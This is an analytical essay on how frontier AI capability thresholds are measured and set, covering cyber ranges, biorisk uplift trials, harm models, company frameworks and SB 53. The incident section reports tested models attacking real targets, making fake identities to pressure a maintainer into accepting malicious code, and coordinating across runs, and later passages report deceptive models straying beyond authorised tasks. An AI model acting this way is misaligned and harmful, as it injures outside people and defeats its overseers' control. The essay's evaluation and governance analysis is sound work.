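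AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that its older exercises remain useful. Even with this limit, the exercises were almost too easy for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the first models to complete The Last Ones. Of the six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five and Mythos Preview on all six. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate how long a task the models could handle.

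Limiting the token budget makes results comparable over the years but understates what the models can do. AISI's main summary figure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the set in May would take an expert 12 hours, so the higher figure is partly an extrapolation.

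Leading models are also getting close to completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues chose the test on 20 July 2026 partly because no model averaged more than 22 steps. Three days later, CAISI and AISI reported an average of 28.5 steps for the leading US models.

Completing the range is still easier than breaking into a well-run company. The simulated network has no defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a path to the goal exists, which a real attacker can't count on. CAISI therefore limits its conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which should be harder and more realistic.

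Failed tests need to be interpreted with the same care. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which covers attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems, so the result was little evidence of its skill with industrial systems. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

### Do biology tests measure the danger?

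Biology has no counterpart to The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological test that was hard enough for current models, was accepted across the field and covered every step from planning to release, but found none. Developers rely heavily on question-based benchmarks. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that in mid-2025 these made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

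The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its designers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. Ho and Berg find that its questions often resemble those in a science quiz. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would be a useful assistant in a biology laboratory. In one part, the model must find errors the designers planted in published protocols. This is an odd measure of danger, because a person with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

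Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, much more informative than WMDP and LAB-Bench. It asks a model to work out what went wrong in a difficult virology experiment, often using images. Many answers depend on tacit knowledge, which scientists learn through practice and rarely write down, and its designers meant the answers to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. By June 2025, models had largely saturated WMDP and LAB-Bench but not the virology test. Anterola and colleagues put the best score on the virology test since then at about 52%.

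Even that score does not show that a novice with a model could do the work. Sceptics point to two obstacles that a written test does not measure. People learn some of the skills only through hands-on practice, and laboratories are expensive to equip and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think the first objection is somewhat overstated, since virologists don't treat manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. They still conclude that the existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build such weapons. But they think Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards in May 2025, because the tests could not rule the danger out.

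Uplift studies address the question more directly by testing people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, on tasks done at a computer. On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the experts' average of 22.1%, while those without scored 5.1%. Across all the benchmarks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a somewhat smaller factor.

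The research organisation Active Site tested novices in a laboratory. Its trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), randomly assigned 77 people to work with language models and 76 with the internet. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three tasks that form the core of a standard virology method: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

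The trial found no uplift on its main outcome, but it was small enough that it could easily have missed some. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have done anything from cutting the novices' chances of success by about three quarters to more than doubling them. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. Active Site's trial had fewer than a quarter of that number in each group.

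Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 51 of 64 with models completed this task (79.7%), against 40 of 64 with the internet (62.5%). If models had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. But the researchers tested four tasks separately, so the chance of at least one such result from luck alone is closer to 10%. Leaving out people who dropped out also makes the randomly assigned groups less certain to be comparable. With everyone included, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

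A real benefit on one task could easily fail to show up in the main outcome, which required completing all three. If 10% of the people who succeed at cell culture also complete the other two tasks, raising the success rate in cell culture from 62.5% to 79.7% would raise overall success only from about 6% to 8%. A model that helps at one stage adds little when nearly everyone fails at another, though this would change quickly if models could also help with that stage.

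The two novice studies used different people and different tasks, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they are a good reason not to assume that a large gain on written questions means a similar gain in the laboratory. They are weaker evidence about current systems, because Active Site tested models from mid-2025.

For later models, Anterola and colleagues draw on trials in which Anthropic scored protocols written by participants. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and with Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in advance as the level of concern. It then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and Anterola and colleagues note that the figures had no confidence intervals, so nobody can tell whether 1.97 was really below 2 or whether Opus 4.6 was really less helpful.

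Larger laboratory trials would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Ho and Berg point out that a trial can overstate the danger if its tasks are too simple, or if it provides equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It can understate the danger if it is too short, or if volunteers try less hard than a determined attacker would. Trials are also expensive, and Ho and Berg suggest running them at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every new model.

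### The cost of realism

A realistic cyber test can put outsiders at risk. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and had run seven models 122 times. In 10 of those runs, models had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

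In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no resulting harm, though it says several attempts came close to succeeding.

AISI had given the models internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, so they had not escaped from a closed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were common among testers and made the scores more realistic. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. Errors in some of the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within its limits. But in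 other runs a model went beyond those limits even though it had what it needed to solve the task.

Confidence intervals like those in the table assume that attempts are independent. In this evaluation, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. If that happened in a scored test, a later success might depend on an earlier attempt's work, and ten attempts would provide less information than ten independent ones.

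AISI responded by building finer network-access controls into its ranges. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is also adding checks that the intended solution works, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. On 1 October it published an update on these security changes and the work that remained.

It has also moved some of this testing into simulations. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. But Astra had behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own test of forbidden shortcuts, so the choice of simulation can reverse the comparison.

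Tighter network controls may by themselves lower a model's score, because the model may lack a tool that a real attacker would download. Anyone comparing results from before and after July 2026 needs to know which network rules applied to each test.

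## How the threshold is set

A developer that puts strict safeguards on every model pays for many it did not need, and one that waits for proof of danger will sometimes act too late. Decision theory has a simple rule for balancing these mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the expected loss that the safeguards prevent if the model does have it. The safeguards are worth their cost when p × L is greater than C, or

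p > C / L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safeguards for one release cost $50 million (C) in computing, staff time and delay, and that they prevent an expected loss of $5 billion (L) if the model can help with a catastrophic attack. C/L is then 0.01, so the developer should apply the safeguards once it sees more than a 1% chance that the model has the capability. If the danger is petty fraud and L is $100 million, the same safeguards are worthwhile only when that chance is above 50%.

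Now suppose that the developer starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the model has the capability, and has only a poor test. A model with the capability passes 90% of the time, but a model without it passes 30% of the time. A pass raises the probability to about 14%, and a fail lowers it to about 0.7%. For petty fraud, neither result justifies the safeguards. For the catastrophic attack, a pass easily justifies them, even though the model probably still lacks the capability. But the initial 5% already justified them. When the possible loss is this severe, only evidence that the capability is absent can change the decision, and here a fail lowers the probability just enough for the developer to do without the safeguards.

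L covers only the loss that the safeguards prevent. If half the attackers get around them, L falls by half. It also falls if a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, because attackers can switch. OpenAI allows for this through "marginal risk", and Google DeepMind states that its framework protects society only if other developers provide similar protection. Each company can therefore reason correctly that its safeguards achieve little, and they can all end up with weak ones. This is a good argument for the common minimum thresholds that Anterola and colleagues propose.

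### Working back from acceptable harm

The rule requires an estimate of L, as does any attempt to derive a capability threshold from the amount of harm society is willing to accept. Anterola and colleagues take their general approach from Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which recommends expected harm as the unit for thresholds on misuse. Rule-makers first decide how much expected harm is acceptable, then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would raise expected harm above that level. The result informs where the capability threshold should go, but does not by itself determine whether a developer may release a model.

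The risk model follows the six steps in Murray and colleagues' *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling* (2025). Analysts choose attack scenarios, break each one into stages, and estimate the harm without AI. They then pick a test score to represent the AI model's ability, estimate how much that ability changes each stage, and add up the results.

For each type of attack, the expected harm in a year is

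E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. Take ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock up a victim's systems and demand payment. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million in harm per success, for a total of $100 billion. It then assumes that public access to Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, and that these would succeed 60% of the time, the model's completion rate on The Last Ones. The extra 5,000 attempts would add $12 billion.

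The paper does the same for ten types of attack, chosen so that their harm without AI adds up to $500 billion a year. The table groups them by the attackers' skill.

| Attacks, from least to most skilled | Yearly harm without AI | Added by public access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses, and ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
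| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown software flaws or through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The last step adjusts for who can use the model, with public access through an API as the baseline of 1. Publishing the model's weights doubles the added harm to $135.8 billion, because anyone could then copy the model and remove its safeguards. With ordinary safety filters, the added harm is $39.3 billion. Limiting access to vetted customers reduces it to $0.32 billion, assuming that vetting stops nearly all low-skilled criminals but misses some state-backed attackers posing as legitimate users.

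If the acceptable amount is $1 billion a year, the developer has to cut effective access to 1/67.9 of the public level, or about 1.5%. For $500 million, the figure is 0.74%. These are targets for auditors to check, not evidence that any existing vetting programme meets them. Choosing the acceptable amount is a value judgement, and Ziosi and colleagues list how much risk to accept among the field's open problems.

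### How much weight the estimate can bear

The $500 billion baseline comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for worldwide security spending. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every later figure scales with the baseline, so the added harm from public access could be from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. As that estimate rises, the matching exposure target falls from about 7.4% to 0.7%. For comparison, people reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report.

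Most of the other inputs are the paper's own assumptions. The figures for the ten types of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion, so they are not ten independent estimates. Some look odd when taken literally. For example, the baseline implies about 1.2 successful attacks a year on a whole country's systems, costing $10 billion each, and attacks that large would be widely reported. The total also includes what companies spend on defence, which is not harm from a successful attack.

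The link between the test score and real attacks is also weak. The 60% success rate comes from a simulated network with no defenders. When the paper instead multiplies estimated success rates for each stage of a similar attack, it gets 8.4%, about a seventh of that. Anterola and colleagues note this gap but don't resolve it. At 8.4%, the $18 billion in the table's third row would fall to about $2.5 billion.

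Other choices make the estimate too low. The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, as if existing criminals would get no help from a public model. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm from that type of attack would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Automation could also raise the number of attempts by far more than 10%, since one person could run many attacks at once.

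The calculation leaves out the benefits to defence, although a model that finds software flaws can also help people fix them. About 73% of the added harm comes from the two least skilled groups of attackers, and the paper rates defensive AI as most mature against their attacks. If defenders prevented half of that harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they prevented all of it, the total would fall to $18.25 billion. The added harm from public access would still exceed $1 billion a year unless defence also worked well against attacks on large companies.

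The $1 billion benchmark is the most awkward choice because it comes from California's SB 53, which refers to more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the benchmark only as a rough reference. The mismatch matters because, by their estimates, only attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole country cost more than $1 billion each on average, and public access to Mythos Preview would add one successful attack of that kind about every 380 years. It would also add an attack through a supplier about every three years. Those attacks average $500 million, and some could pass $1 billion.

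A threshold meant to prevent catastrophes therefore depends most on the bottom rows of the table, where the paper assumes the model helps least. The amount of help it assumes there is probably too low for Astra, which successfully attacked a browser and an operating system in OpenAI's tests.

The harm estimate also has little effect on where the capability threshold is set. By the paper's calculation, a model that never completes The Last Ones would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year if the public could use it, so a strict $1 billion limit on acceptable harm would restrict that model too. Anterola and colleagues instead set their lowest threshold at the first time a model completes the range, because none had done so before 2026. They say they would keep this threshold even if the dollar figures changed. They suggest higher thresholds for finding software flaws without human help and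 for breaking into hardened targets.

The estimate is more useful for choosing between kinds of release. Across the whole range for the baseline, it stays above $1 billion for public access and below that for vetted customers. The second result depends on unmeasured assumptions about how well vetting works. Checking them would mean measuring how often false identities pass the checks, how often users get around the safeguards, and how easily someone could steal an account or the model itself.

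### Why biology has no number

The same formula applies to biological weapons, with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but there are almost no past attacks to supply the inputs. N is close to zero, nobody has observed a modern attacker complete the whole process, and the harm per success is hypothetical. Estimates of cybercrime can be checked against records of real breaches. Anterola and colleagues conclude that estimates for biology can draw on expert opinion but cannot be validated in this way, and they decline to give a number.

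One proposed calculation divides an attack into six stages, from planning and obtaining materials to delivery and avoiding detection. If every stage has to succeed, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning the attack correctly and then a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing everything after that. Perfect planning advice would raise the overall chance only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Most existing tests measure planning and written knowledge rather than the later stages.

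This is less reassuring if attackers can try several routes. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, an attacker who tries all three has a 27% chance of succeeding with at least one. Laboratory automation and specialised biological design tools may also make the later stages easier. The paper treats the physical difficulty of the work as a barrier that someone needs to keep checking.

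A future threshold could use expert estimates of how much AI raises the chance of success at each of the difficult stages, with a range for the experts' uncertainty. A computer would draw many combinations from those ranges and calculate the overall increase in the chance of success for each. The threshold would be met if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a figure fixed in advance, such as a doubling. A 10% chance of a doubling would therefore be enough, which follows the same logic as the C/L rule. No group has yet published the estimates this method needs.

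### What the company thresholds say

Companies have already set thresholds without such calculations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* all describe their thresholds in words. The table paraphrases the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (April 2026) |
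|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. Critical: does the same against many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training. Upper: significantly helps stronger teams cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
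| Automated AI research | Critical: produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates | The company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could create new ones. OpenAI still used its 2025 definition of Critical when it assessed Astra in September 2026, though it had announced in August that it would revise the framework.

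OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, so testers can check them directly, although words such as "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation. Google DeepMind's thresholds describe the resulting harm, which is closer to what matters, but applying them requires estimates of attempts, success rates and damage that are as uncertain as the $67.9 billion figure. The framework's wording also leaves unclear how much harm is "severe". A model could meet OpenAI's threshold for High without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold.

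Anthropic had a cyber category but never finished it. Version 2.2 of its policy stated that destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks but that the exact threshold was unclear. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category, though Anthropic continued to test for cyber abilities.

The three companies' thresholds are most alike in biology, where the lower ones all concern help to people without deep expertise. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as over its lower threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 that year, but Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own. Gemini may have been less helpful, or Google DeepMind may have required stronger evidence, and the wording of the thresholds is not enough to tell which. Anterola and colleagues therefore trust a shared measurement more than shared wording.

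### From named tests to arguments

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy named in advance the tests that would indicate that a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.2, from April 2026, no longer names such tests. For the lower biological threshold, it calls for "a compelling argument" that a model does not make it significantly more likely that individuals or small teams will cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic makes that argument in the document it publishes with each model.

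Anthropic's comments on Claude Opus 4.7, published the same month, suggest why it wanted more room for judgement. It considered even its lower biological threshold too loosely defined to be confident about whether a model passes it, and the upper one was even less clearly defined. On a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on new weapons, but Anthropic said this reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the upper threshold and said it would probably reword it.

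Anthropic is right that a fixed test can become too easy or can measure something that no longer matters. A numerical cutoff can also be arbitrary. In one of Anthropic's own biological trials, Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 against a level of concern of 2, but the trial was too small for that difference to be meaningful.

The objection is that an argument is harder to audit than a number. An outsider could at least see that 1.97 was below the threshold of 2, complain that the sample was too small and ask for a larger trial. Whether an argument is "compelling" depends on the reader, and the company that wants to release the model also decides what its threshold means. If Anthropic can set aside the literal reading of its threshold for Opus 4.7, outsiders need to know in advance which reading will apply to the next model.

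OpenAI is also moving towards written arguments, in its case about whether training is safe to continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI aspires to turn these documents into safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that some other safety-critical industries use, but accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

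A company could make a broad argument for safety and also state in advance which results would invalidate it, such as an uplift at or above a set level in a trial of a specified size. It could still respond to dangers that the tests miss, but it could not explain away a bad result after seeing it.

### Acting without definitive evidence

When results are uncertain, OpenAI has treated a model as over the threshold if it could not show otherwise. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the High threshold for biology, but treated the model as High. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was also provisional and precautionary.

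Astra is the most demanding case so far. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. The next day it announced stricter isolation for testing, more protection for the model's weights and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. It released the model two days later with further safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

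If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have run Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days. Those days would have included the most dangerous tests, because some of the evidence came from having Astra attack real software. AISI's July incident, in which models under test acted against real people and organisations, shows why a developer should have strong controls before it collects such evidence.

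The precaution had large drawbacks, all of which belong in C, though they are hard to separate from OpenAI's response to another event. In an earlier cyber test, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. It also expects its release safeguards to slow down some legitimate security work.

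The C/L rule can justify these costs even if the capability turns out to be absent, so the confirmation in September does not show that OpenAI drew the line in the right place. "Cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, so one expert might use it for a 1% chance and another for 30%. If it covers every chance above zero, it will eventually apply to every model, including harmless ones. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by publishing its estimate of p, even as a wide range, and the level at which it would act.

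OpenAI's ratings already distinguish less between its newest models than they used to. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, are both rated Critical for cyberattack and High for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capability, so testers still have to decide whether a model reaches Critical in biology.

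The two models differ on a third rating, AI self-improvement, where Astra is High and Sol is not. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in this category if it helps OpenAI as much as hiring a strong mid-career engineer for each of its researchers would. OpenAI can assess that by looking at how the model helps its staff. The Critical level also depends on how fast AI itself is improving.

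### Thresholds based on the rate of progress

Automated AI research could make many dangers arrive sooner, before defences are ready. Because it has no single route to harm, its risk can't be estimated by multiplying the number of attempts by a success rate. All three companies therefore have a threshold that refers to the speed of progress.

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. A doubled rate would then mean a gain of 81 times (9 × 9) in a year. This bar is much higher than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

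OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anterola and colleagues show that this can amount to the same extra progress as a rule requiring double speed for a year. A year at double speed adds one year of progress. At five times the normal speed, each month adds four months of progress, so three months also add one year.

One proposal sets a common minimum of five times the normal rate of capability progress for at least three months. The rate is the change in a company's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, from one model to another, divided by the time between the two models. The normal rate has to come from a fixed period in the past. If it were updated each year, steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline, and no model might ever cross the threshold.

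Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, compared with a baseline of 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the baseline, well short of the threshold of five times. The scores were read from a published document and are imprecise. An error of one point in each score could put the ratio anywhere between 2.1 and 3.4, still below the threshold.

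The verdict would be less clear under Anthropic's rule, since 2.7 is above 2. But the period was only about four and a half months, and the gain above the normal trend was 10 points, or roughly seven months of extra progress rather than a full year. Anthropic's rule also requires that automation plausibly explain much of the acceleration. A benchmark score cannot show this, because more computing power could have the same effect.

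The proposed minimum has a larger gap. A company that progressed at three times the normal rate for a year would gain two extra years of progress, twice what Anthropic's rule requires, without crossing a fivefold threshold. A limit on total extra progress would cover both a short burst and a long acceleration.

Measuring the rate of progress also detects an acceleration late. The gain from one model to the next occurs before the newer model can help with research, so the following gain may be larger. A company could also hide an acceleration by delaying a release, unless auditors can see when training finished. Anthropic's wording partly avoids these problems because it covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

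Anthropic has already relied on that part of the wording. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of the company's research acceleration, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This is consistent with the C/L rule, since a developer that waits to observe a doubling may have little time left to prepare. A company that overstates its progress in a securities filing risks legal trouble, but investors may also welcome news that its research is speeding up. An outside reviewer can check an observed rate against scores and dates, but would need Anthropic's internal forecasts to check an expected one.

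## Who checks the measure and what a crossed threshold requires

Anthropic applied its own rule to its own forecasts when it reported in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. Developers also choose and run the measure under most laws that now cover frontier models. These laws differ from voluntary policies mainly in what a developer must publish and who can penalise it for ignoring its own rule.

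| | Who chooses the measure | Who runs it | What a crossing triggers | If the developer ignores the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company frameworks | The company | The company, sometimes with outside testers | The safeguards or pause that the company promised | Damage to its reputation |
| California's SB 53 | The company, in a framework it must publish | The company | Whatever its framework promises | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
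| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The company, in a framework it must publish | The company | Whatever its framework promises | Fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | The company, within criteria set by the code | The company, and the EU's AI Office if it chooses | The safeguards in the company's framework, plus any corrections the Office requests | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

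### What companies have promised

By December 2025, all twelve company policies in METR's comparison described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven included measures to protect model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a release. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capability during testing.

Only Magic and xAI had thresholds but made no commitment on elicitation. METR also singles out these two companies for relying heavily on benchmark numbers. A numerical threshold is easy for outsiders to check, but a developer that tests with a small token budget or a poor prompt can stay below it without breaking any promise.

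METR recorded whether each element was present but did not grade it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with quotations and reasons.

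Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from not making promises that at least one competitor had already made.

The study grades thresholds under risk analysis, where a company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then turn that limit into pairs of indicators, each with a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that safeguards must meet once the sign appears. The median score for this part was 17%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 39%, the lowest such figure among the four parts. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable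 condition.

These scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short policy scores badly. The criteria are also partly the graders' own, since they follow an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Some of the vagueness in the policies is deliberate. Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its policy as a source of flexibility while the science is unsettled.

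Vagueness about decisions is harder to defend. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider can't tell whether a company has kept its promise to consider them. It is often unclear who has the final say, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

A company can still act on its tests without outside pressure. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had decided to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

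This was a failure of propensity, which no capability threshold would have caught. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month under a Critical cyber rating, so a high capability rating does not by itself stop a release. The decision not to release the failed model is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial loss because of a test result. It is weaker evidence for self-regulation in general, because OpenAI chose the standard, judged the result and decided what should follow. If OpenAI had released the model, outsiders might never have learned of the failure.

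### California's law and the missing common threshold

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

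California's AI safety law requires developers it covers to publish a report with the results of their risk assessments before releasing a new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties.

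The law does not set the level of any threshold, the test behind it or the safeguards that must follow. Suppose two developers each have a model that completes a cyber range in 2 of 10 attempts. The first developer's framework requires stronger safeguards after a single completion, and the second's requires them only once a model succeeds in half its attempts. If both release their models without the safeguards, the danger to the public is the same, but the first developer has broken its framework and risks a fine, while the second has complied with the law.

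A developer that dislikes its own threshold can also change it. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the state does not have to approve either. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make few or vague promises. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, and a violation is especially hard to prove when a company's policy says it "may consider" a pause.

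Checking compliance is the other weak point. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law does protect employees who report dangers, which matters because they may be the only people who know that a test was weak or that a company ignored its result.

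The penalty is also small. The largest fine for a single violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. If the safeguards for a release cost $50 million, a developer that skipped them would save fifty times that fine. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public case would hurt the company's reputation, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

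The best defence of SB 53 is that it was meant to gather evidence for later rules. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe the dilemma behind it, in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies a role in verifying their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

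Cyber tests become outdated quickly, which supports this argument. A law that named The Last Ones in 2025 would already need rewriting, because the best model was usually completing the test by July 2026. But this objection applies only to writing a test into a statute, since a regulator with the power to update a common threshold could replace a test once models had mastered it.

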